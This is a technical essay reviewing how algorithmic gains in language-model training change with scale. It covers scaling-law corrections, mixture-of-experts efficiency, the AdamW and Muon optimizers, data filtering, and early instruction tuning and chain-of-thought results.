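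Gundlach and colleagues raise a more basic caveat themselves, that nobody knows which rule many developers followed. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the rule in the table would have given it about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Under the originally published constants, GPT-3's actual split used about three times as much compute as necessary, while strict use of the rule would have used eleven times as much. For Gopher the factors were about four and thirteen. The corrected constants roughly halve the factors for the splits that developers actually used. Forethought describes the gain as tenfold or more at frontier scale, but this is a comparison with models that nobody seems to have built. A factor of two to four is a better estimate of the gain for the largest models of 2020 and 2021.

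### Why the small runs misled

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, many of them tiny. The researchers' mistakes affected the results most for the smallest models, which skewed the slope of the fitted line and every extrapolation from it.

One mistake was to leave some parameters out of the count of model size. A language model needs a table of embeddings, which turns each entry in its vocabulary into a list of numbers, and a final layer that turns its internal numbers into a score for every entry. Kaplan's group left these out because the results then looked more regular. They hardly matter in a large model, but they can be most of a small one. By the relation that Pearce and Song fitted, a model with a million other parameters has nearly five million in its embeddings, while a model with a billion others has only 47 million. The second model is a thousand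 times the size of the first if embeddings are ignored, but only about 180 times if they are counted. Ignoring them therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

Pearce and Song tested how much of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results came from leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which the optimal model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.5, removed the embeddings from the count, and simulated runs over the range of sizes in Kaplan's 2020 study. The simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five very small models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

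Porian and colleagues instead reproduced the original experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. The 2020 study's raw exponent was 0.88, which a correction for batch size reduced to 0.73. Counting the final layer's computation lowered the reproduction's exponent from 0.84 to 0.71.

The next problem was warmup, the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. Kaplan's group warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training by then, but they did best when they trained longer to get through the warmup. This made small runs appear to need a lot of data, and made the need for data appear to grow slowly with compute. Shortening the warmup for small models brought the exponent to 0.60. With the original batches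 of half a million tokens, the best small models had taken only a few hundred steps. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50.

Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the schedule that lowers the learning rate later in training. Matching that schedule to each run's length does lower the loss, but it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without decaying the learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule had little effect on the exponent.

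Long warmup and large batches in the original experiments made small models look worse than they were, while leaving the final layer out of the compute count made them appear to use less compute. Porian and colleagues found that the two errors nearly canceled, so the original plot of loss against compute was close to the one from well-tuned runs, even though the recommended split was wrong.

Kaplan and colleagues did notice that their scaling laws would contradict each other at larger scales. Their rule increased the data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that amount of data could support. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10^24 FLOP and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be off by about a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down before then. They suggested that this point might mark the best performance a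 Transformer could reach. The Chinchilla results point to a simpler explanation, that the models needed more text.

### Training small models for longer

Both rules minimize the loss for a given amount of training compute and don't count the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. Developers now routinely train models well past the Chinchilla ratio for this reason. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

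According to the Chinchilla formula, a model with 26 to 34 billion parameters could have matched Llama 3 8B's loss with between a fifth and a half of the training compute, depending on the constants. But each token users ran through it would have taken three to four times as much compute. With either set of constants, the smaller model uses less compute overall once users have run about 10 trillion tokens through it. These figures are only approximate, because the formula is also unreliable for models trained on so much data for their size.

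Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, among models anyone can download, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those used for any one token) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives a ratio of 484 for Kimi K2, a large Chinese model from July 2025. Some very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B at 39 tokens per parameter, have stayed closer to the Chinchilla rule. Even for these models, developers now treat that rule as a starting point and depart from it on purpose, and they do not use the Kaplan rule.

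Compute-equivalent gain, a measure of algorithmic progress, counts only training compute. A developer who trains a small model for longer therefore appears to have become less efficient, even if training and using the model takes less compute in total.

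## Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary, or dense, Transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so developers can add parameters with almost no increase in training compute. Such models usually reach a lower loss than dense ones trained with the same compute. It is less clear whether this advantage grows or shrinks with scale. The best-known 2022 study found that it shrank and later ones found that it grew, largely because the studies used different training lengths.

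### How routing works

After the attention step, each layer of a Transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks side by side, called experts, and a small extra network called a router that chooses among them:

1. The router multiplies the token's internal list of numbers, x, by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
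2. It picks the K experts with the highest scores and turns the scores into weights, g.
3. Only those K experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight. With two experts chosen, the result is g₁·f₁(x) + g₂·f₂(x).

The weights also let the router learn. Choosing an expert is all-or-nothing, so training can't directly show whether a different choice would have been better, but it can raise or lower the weight of a chosen expert. Without correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. Developers therefore penalize uneven use during training, or reassign tokens so that every expert gets the same number. Despite their name, the experts don't obviously specialize by subject. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, note that even leading models have yet to show clear specialization.

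For example, a Transformer with 20 layers, a width of 1,000 and the usual proportions has 4 million attention parameters and 8 million feed-forward parameters in each layer, or 240 million in all. Replacing each feed-forward network with 64 experts of the same size gives each layer 4 + 64 × 8 = 516 million parameters, or 10.3 billion in all. If each token goes to only one expert per layer, it still passes through just 240 million parameters, plus about a million in the routers. The total parameter count rises 43-fold, while the active parameter count, which determines the compute per token, barely changes.

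### Clark's shrinking benefit

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind. They combined six sizes of Transformer with 2 to 512 experts and three methods of routing, and the largest models had 200 billion total parameters. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. The losses fit a formula in the number of active parameters, N, and the number of experts, E:

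log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

The effect of adding experts depends on b + c·log N, where N is the number of active parameters and the logarithm is to base 10. For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, so doubling the number of experts cuts the loss by about 2.5% in a model with 100 million active parameters and by 1.9% in one with a billion. The benefit disappears at 937 billion active parameters for this method and at around 85 billion for the other two. The full formula replaces the number of experts, E, with an adjusted count, because the benefit levels off when there are very many experts.

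All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the formula can also give a compute-equivalent gain for that amount. With 64 experts, the gain over a dense model is about 4.6 times at 100 million active parameters, 3.1 times at a billion and, by extrapolation, 2.1 times at 10 billion. Routing still helped at every size Clark and colleagues tested, and they expected the cutoff to rise with more training tokens.

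That caveat proved important because the cutoff describes a model that nobody would sensibly train. With 130 billion training tokens, a model with 100 million active parameters gets 1,300 tokens per parameter, while one with 937 billion active parameters gets 0.14. The Chinchilla rule would call for about 19 trillion tokens for the larger model.

Limiting the amount of training text also hurts a mixture of experts more than a dense model. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, each expert sees on average a 64th of the text. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) estimated the best use of 10^20 FLOP for each kind of model. The best dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and trains on 24.9 billion tokens. Their formula, fitted to more than 280 runs, allows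 the benefit of experts to shrink as models grow on fixed data and to grow as the data increases. When they chose the best split of compute between model size and data for each kind of model, the compute saved by using experts increased with scale.

### Smaller experts and longer training

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, had already reversed Clark's conclusion. They varied both the training length and the size of the experts, which they measured by granularity, G. At a granularity of 8, each standard expert becomes eight small ones and each token goes to eight small experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same. But the router has many more combinations to choose from. With 64 standard experts, it can choose one in 64 ways, while it can choose eight of the 512 small experts in about 10^17 ways.

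They ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, using 16 to 130 billion tokens and granularities from 1 to 16. They kept the expert layers at 64 times the size of an ordinary feed-forward network, and used the same peak learning rate in every run. The fitted formula adds granularity to the Chinchilla form:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Comparing this fit with a separate one for dense models, they calculated that a dense Transformer would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much beyond 10^25 FLOP. The rise from 20 to 40 is an increase of about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute.

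The direction of this result is more believable than its magnitude. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. A 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP means a dense model would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP to match, about 100 times the compute of the largest dense run in the study. None of the dense runs was close to the best split between model size and data, and even the most balanced had nearly 190 tokens per parameter.

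Another problem is that estimates of the irreducible loss, the lowest loss any model could reach, differ widely. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a value of 0.47, whereas Gundlach and colleagues use 1.9 for the same web text, tokenized the same way. By 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the Krajewski formula predicts a loss of 1.69, which is already below Gundlach and colleagues' minimum. The 40-fold figure relies on extrapolating much further, so it deserves very little weight.

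The shared learning rate probably favored the mixture of experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues later found that models with more experts need lower learning rates. If their rule extends to 64 experts, the best learning rate is about 0.0006 for a mixture of experts with 85 million active parameters and about 0.0017 for a dense model of that size. The 2024 experiments used 0.0002 for both, which is below both values, but further below the dense model's. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) also finds that the best learning rate and batch size change when a model uses only a 64th of its experts, even with the same data and number of active parameters.

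Krajewski and colleagues attribute Clark's result to the fixed 130 billion tokens, arguing that a dense model can beat a mixture-of-experts model when both are badly undertrained. That is plausible, but their own formula never predicts that the dense model wins at 130 billion tokens. The later joint formula, in which the number of experts affects how the loss responds to both model size and data, supports the explanation better.

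### A sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, made the most careful estimate of the gain itself. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, and compared designs at budgets from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They set the learning rate and batch size for each budget, and trained each model on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens because developers usually overtrain. Each comparison held the computation per token fixed and changed one design feature. This method assumes that the features act mostly independently, which they list as a limitation.

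Their formula gives the gain directly, as a power of the share of experts in use, A:

gain = (A + 0.0163)^p, where p = 1.23 − 0.0761·log C + a term for granularity

As compute rises, p becomes more negative, which means a larger gain because A is well below 1. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts, each a 24th of the standard size, the gain is about 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 4.6 at 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. It grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the Transformer's gain over the LSTM nearly doubled. Extrapolating to 10^24 FLOP would give a gain of 11.5, but no experiment in the study came near that scale.

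Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction on a larger run. They trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times as much compute, but the final losses were within 0.01 of each other. The mixture of experts had a slightly higher average score on standard tests, 45.5 against 44.0. Despite the similar loss, it did much worse on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 35.7 against 48.0.

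The smaller model's run took roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, more than ten times the largest budget used to compare designs. At that largest budget, the formula gives a gain of only about 5. If the gain had stopped growing there, the mixture of experts would have been clearly behind in this test. The test is therefore fairly good evidence that the gain keeps growing up to about 10^22 FLOP, at least for this design and when measured by loss.

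Several differences help explain why this estimate is so much lower than 20. Tian and colleagues activated about one routed expert in 32, while the 2024 study activated the equivalent of one in 64, and sparser models save more compute. Tian and colleagues also tuned the training settings for each budget and did not have to extrapolate the dense models as far. The sevenfold figure is therefore the better guide, although a sparser design could save more.

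More recent papers support the same conclusion. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) finds that sparser models reach a lower loss at each of five compute budgets. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) adds "null" experts that perform no computation, so some tokens use less compute than others, and reports larger gains at larger scales.

### Memory and communication

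These gains are measured only in arithmetic. A computer has to store all of a model's parameters, including those a given token doesn't use. At two bytes per parameter, the 10.3-billion-parameter example above takes up about 21 gigabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for the dense model it came from. Large models spread their experts over many chips, so each layer must send a token's numbers to the chips that hold its chosen experts and then collect the results. If one expert gets too many tokens, the other chips have to wait for its chip to finish.

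Smaller experts require more routing. Krajewski and colleagues found that one small model improved fastest in wall-clock time when its experts were split 8 ways. At 16 ways, the extra routing time outweighed the benefit. A sevenfold saving in FLOP can therefore be a considerably smaller saving in time or money.

Li and colleagues made a much stricter comparison, giving both kinds of model the same total number of parameters as well as the same compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. At both sizes, the best mixture of experts used about 20% of its parameters for each token. The 2-billion-parameter version beat a dense model trained with the same compute and nearly matched one trained with 1.8 times as much. Interpolating between the two dense models implies that a dense model would need about 1.4 times the compute to match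 it.

The winning mixture-of-experts model had trained on 4.6 times as much text as the dense one. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by repeating a smaller dataset, and the mixture of experts still had the lower average error. But at 7 billion parameters, repeating the data reduced its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give.

Limited memory can even reverse the effect of scale. Ludziejewski and colleagues used their formula to calculate the best number of experts for a model that must fit, together with its working data, into a given amount of memory:

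| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB (a consumer graphics card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

As training compute grows, the best model has more active parameters, which leaves less memory for inactive ones. On a single H100, a mixture of experts is predicted to be better than a dense model (one with a single expert) at a budget of 10^22 FLOP but worse at 10^24. These predictions are based on models with at most 5 billion parameters, so the exact numbers are uncertain. A frontier developer can mostly avoid the memory limit by adding chips as its training budget grows, but someone who has to run a model on one machine can't.

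### The flat twofold gain in the MIT estimate

Gundlach and colleagues assign mixture-of-experts models a gain of 2 at every scale. They took this figure from earlier studies instead of testing it, because these models are hard to train well at small sizes. Forethought argues that the figure is too low, citing the estimates of 7 and 20. One of the earlier studies, by Li and colleagues, compared models with equal total parameters. That condition is reasonable when memory is limited, but it removes most of the advantage of a mixture of experts, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is meant to count only training compute.

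Replacing the gain of 2 with Tian and colleagues' formula would give a gain of about 7.4 at the 2023 compute frontier. The MIT total for algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 would rise from 3,360 to about 12,500, and its scale-dependent share, measured logarithmically, would rise from 88% to about 97%. These figures are upper limits for that period because most studies of how to choose the size and number of experts came later. Gundlach and colleagues exclude improvements from those choices for that reason, and a gain of 2 may be about right for the models of 2023.

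A flat gain is harder to defend for progress since 2023. Under the Ant Group formula, the gain from switching from dense models is about 2.5 times as large at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^18. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, the measured gain over dense Transformers would rise by about 15% a year without new inventions, whereas a flat gain would show no progress.

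## Optimizers and data filtering: gains that may shrink with scale

Small experiments can also make a technique look better than it is in a large run. A forecaster who assumes that small-scale gains carry over to frontier models will then overestimate algorithmic progress. Researchers have reported shrinking gains from better optimizers and from stricter selection of training text, both heavily studied kinds of improvement. Much of the shrinkage for optimizers probably comes from how the researchers tuned their experiments. The shrinkage for text selection looks real, although the scale at which the gain runs out is very uncertain.

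### What AdamW and Muon do to a gradient

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter w, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

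m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero, and λ sets its strength.

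AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices. Muon, which dates from 2024, works on a whole matrix at once. It keeps a running average M of the matrix's gradients, which linear algebra can break into a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength:

M = U·Σ·Vᵀ

The strengths are the entries of Σ. Muon drops them and updates the matrix with U·Vᵀ. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, all three become roughly 1, so the network also learns from patterns that the strongest one would otherwise have dominated. Computing the exact decomposition is slow, so Muon approximates U·Vᵀ with several rounds of matrix multiplication. Developers usually keep AdamW for the embeddings and other parameters that Muon doesn't suit.

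### A speed-up that fell from 1.4 to 1.1

Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed to halve the compute needed for training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these claims to weak baselines. Several studies had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3's recipe. When Wen's group changed only the learning rate in that recipe, a model with 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have appeared twice as fast as AdamW only because AdamW was poorly tuned.

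They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. This search would have taken too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller models. To calculate each speed-up, they estimated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to reach the same loss with a model of the same size.

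No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best, including Muon, all used matrix operations, and their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times in the largest. After training on 193 billion tokens, the largest Muon model averaged 67.0 on a set of standard tests, compared with 67.2 for AdamW. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

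These figures simplify the relationship with compute. At a fixed model size, the advantage of the matrix-based optimizers grew with the amount of training data, so the effect of extra compute on that advantage depended on whether it went into a larger model or a longer run.

### Tuning errors that look like effects of scale

A comparison of two methods mixes the true gain with the quality of each method's tuning:

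measured gain = true gain × (waste of the older method / waste of the newer method)

Suppose a newer optimizer's true compute gain over AdamW is 1.4 at every scale. If AdamW's settings make it need twice as much compute as it would with the best ones, the measured gain is 2.8. If AdamW is well tuned but the newer optimizer's settings become slightly worse as models grow, until it needs 1.27 times as much compute as it would with its best settings, the measured gain falls to 1.1. With a scaling exponent of 0.050, that mistuning raises the loss by only 1.2%, which is easy to miss.

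Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured such an error directly, testing a variant of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both methods, the variant saved a factor of 1.52 in compute on the smallest model. After Xin tuned both, the saving was 1.03. The trend with scale reversed as well:

| Active parameters | Variant's advantage with shared settings (bits per byte) | Advantage after tuning both methods (bits per byte) |
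|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

(Bits per byte is another way to express the loss.) The shared settings were wrong for both methods, but they hurt ordinary Muon more. As the models grew, the best settings moved closer to the shared ones, so the penalty shrank and the variant's advantage seemed to shrink too. The growth in that advantage after tuning is only weak evidence about Muon, because the models are tiny and Xin ran each setting only once at the two larger sizes. The experiment still clearly shows how an undertuned baseline can inflate a gain and reverse its apparent trend.

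In Wen's experiments, AdamW was well tuned, and Muon was more likely to have been poorly tuned. As models grew, the researchers retuned AdamW's learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size, but for Muon they retuned only the learning rate. They left Muon's other settings fixed because that had seemed safe in models of up to about 500 million parameters.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, give a reason why this would hurt Muon in particular. Weight decay shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction η·λ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, and they found that the best fraction is inversely proportional to the network's width. For AdamW, theory says η should fall in the same way, so a constant λ works well. Muon's η for the inner layers should stay about the same as the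 network widens, so a constant λ makes the decay too strong. Wen's largest model was three times as wide as the smallest, which would make the decay about three times too strong unless a lower learning rate compensated.

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used rules to scale the learning rate and weight decay for larger models, including those trained with AdamW. Muon's gain stayed near 1.4 up to 1.4 billion parameters, and two other matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, did about as well. When the researchers kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the gains quickly disappeared. Applying AdamW's scaling rules to Muon left a gain of less than 1.1 at the largest size, close to what Wen's group had found. Changing the rule-based settings by a factor of two in either direction didn't improve the larger models, which is good evidence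 that the settings were close to optimal.

A follow-up from Wen's group suggests the same. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again had an advantage of about 10% over AdamW. With the new rule, Muon's advantage was 20% to 30% and grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with the new rule finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, though the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

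The fall from 1.4 to 1.1 therefore seems specific to Muon with a particular weight-decay rule. The better-tuned experiments are consistent with a steady gain of 1.2 to 1.5, but they cover a narrow range of compute. By the six-operations estimate, Qiu's largest runs used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, around fifty times as much as the smallest. A gain that changed by a few percent with each tenfold increase in compute would look constant over that range.

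### Muon in large training runs

Developers have adopted Muon for much larger models. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a roughly twofold gain over AdamW in scaling experiments and used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens (Liu, Su and colleagues, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, 2025). Wen's group criticized that study for using the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon. Their developers presumably didn't expect it to be worse than AdamW, but we can't tell how large the gain was without a matching AdamW run for each model.

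The best public comparison at large scale comes from NVIDIA. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion total parameters, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest Muon model finished with a lower loss than its AdamW counterpart, even though it processed twice as many tokens per update. It did better on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) and worse on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The optimizer may not explain all of the difference, because only the Muon run increased its batch size gradually at the start. Khona and colleagues didn't calculate a compute-equivalent gain, but their results make it unlikely that Muon falls behind AdamW at this scale.

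Larger batches could even increase Muon's gain. Developers use them to keep more chips busy, but beyond some point AdamW learns less from each token. In the NVIDIA experiments, Muon tolerated larger batches better. Qiu and colleagues used batches of only 0.12 million tokens, compared with 25 million or more at NVIDIA, so they expected the gain they found to be a lower limit.

SOAP had a more serious problem with scale. It rotates the gradient into more convenient coordinates before applying an AdamW-like update, and to save time its standard code recalculates the rotation only about every ten steps. In a model with 621 million parameters, this caused oscillations that eventually died out, but at 8 billion parameters it made training diverge. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the rotation at every step with the latest gradient. A team that had tested only the smaller model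 would have had a warning, but probably wouldn't have rejected SOAP because of it.

Most of these comparisons count tokens or the model's own arithmetic and leave out the work done by the optimizer. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW trained language models in less time because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), which covers image-generating models with 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters, Muon had the lower loss per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. Good engineering can reduce the overhead to less than 10% per step, according to earlier studies that Wen's group cites, but even that would cancel a noticeable part of a 1.4-fold gain.

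### Why strict filtering suits small runs

Developers get most of their pretraining text from web crawls, which contain a lot of spam, page menus and garbled text. A filter scores each document and keeps the best. Developers with a small compute budget can train a model on only a tiny fraction of the web, so it makes sense to use the best documents. A small model also has little spare capacity for learning patterns in low-quality text.

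A large training run can use up a filtered dataset. DCLM-Baseline, which is strictly filtered, keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP uses all of it once, and a model with a trillion parameters would need more than five passes. Eventually, a model learns less from repeated text than from lower-quality new text. Developers who train smaller models for longer run out of filtered text with even less compute.

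In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested how far this extends. They couldn't afford to train on the whole crawl, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each as if it were all the text available. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, repeating the text as needed, and measured the loss on three cleaner datasets.

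The experiments on the smallest sample compared unfiltered text with five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. With little compute, unfiltered text was the worst choice. For models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filters after enough training. For models with 15 million parameters, it had not overtaken most of the filters even after 100 billion tokens. The test was extreme for strict filters, since 2% of the sample is only 14 million tokens, but in the larger models unfiltered text also beat filters that kept about half of the text.

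The crossover point moved quickly as the supply of text grew. The table shows roughly when a billion-parameter model did better on unfiltered text than on text selected by RefinedWeb's filter, which keeps 13%. The compute figures use the six-operations estimate.

| Text available before filtering (tokens) | Passes through the unfiltered text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 4 × 10^18 |
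| 2 billion | 3 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 6 × 10^20 |

Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended the pattern to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens and projected that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. Two extrapolation methods gave similar answers, but both start from samples at most 1/24,000 the size of the full pool. The experiments also left out synthetic text, mixture-of-experts models and any training after pretraining.

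The researchers suggest that a large model can process bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text. In one test, they added documents with randomly shuffled words. This hurt the smallest model, but one with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled documents than without them, except when the shuffled documents outnumbered the originals eight to one. Text that confidently gives wrong answers should be more harmful, because extra capacity doesn't help a model identify the right answer. In a small check of several subjects, documents supporting a correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

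### Better datasets in larger runs

The gain from filtering can shrink long before it disappears. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and tested four cutoffs. The best share of documents to keep rose from 3% at 10^20 FLOP to 30% at 10^23. No model read the same text twice, so running out of text can't fully explain the rise. In the fitted rule, the best share grows as C^0.25, so keeping everything would become best at around 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. That is far below 10^30, but the rule is for a different collection of text and a different filter, and four cutoffs are limited evidence for it.

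There may be no general trend in how the best filtering cutoff changes with compute. In similar experiments with a common type of quality filter, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear relationship between the two after allowing for noise. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), a study of models trained on captioned images, had argued that developers should choose the cutoff to fit their compute budget.

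Some evidence suggests that better data keeps at least part of its advantage as models grow. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that filtering improved average results on eight tasks for models of various sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets using models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For some tests, such as MMLU, small runs helped predict which dataset would be better at the largest size. However, a dataset can stay ahead while its lead shrinks, and both studies used far less compute than frontier training runs.

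*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Choosing better text can give a lasting advantage when the training text has the wrong mix for the intended use, because it lowers the loss that the model eventually approaches. If the mix is already right, selecting the most informative examples only gets the model to the same result sooner, and the advantage fades as training continues. A filter that corrects a shortage of computer code might therefore remain useful in a frontier run, while one that only picks out well-written web pages might not.

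Data gains measured in small runs are therefore a poor guide to gains in frontier runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) attribute most pretraining gains at 10^19 FLOP to better data but warn that larger models may benefit less. Current runs are too small to reach Mohri's crossover, where filtering stops helping, but a filter's gain could fall well below its small-scale value long before that point.

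## Instruction tuning, step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning

Techniques involving architecture, data and optimizers apply during pretraining. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions, works through problems in steps and completes long tasks. When several of these methods were new, they either did nothing for small models or made them worse, but the model size at which they start to work has since fallen considerably.

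### Two early thresholds

A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks phrased as instructions, paired with good responses. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google took 62 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and question answering, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets by type of task and tested each model only on types left out of its tuning. Their main model, with 137 billion parameters, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. The tuning took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP by the six-operations estimate, a tiny amount compared with the compute used for pretraining.

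Wei and colleagues then tuned models of five sizes. Tuning made the models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse at unfamiliar tasks, and made those with 68 billion and 137 billion much better. A team whose largest model had 8 billion parameters would have concluded, correctly for its own models, that instruction tuning hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity, whereas the large ones had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They didn't test this explanation. They also had no model between 8 billion and 68 billion parameters, so the threshold could have been anywhere in that range.

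Chain-of-thought prompting requires no training. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, with the intermediate steps written out, and the model imitates them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested this on five families of models. With eight such examples, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 57% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K test, up from 18% when the examples gave only answers. Models well below 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the method starts to beat direct answering at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

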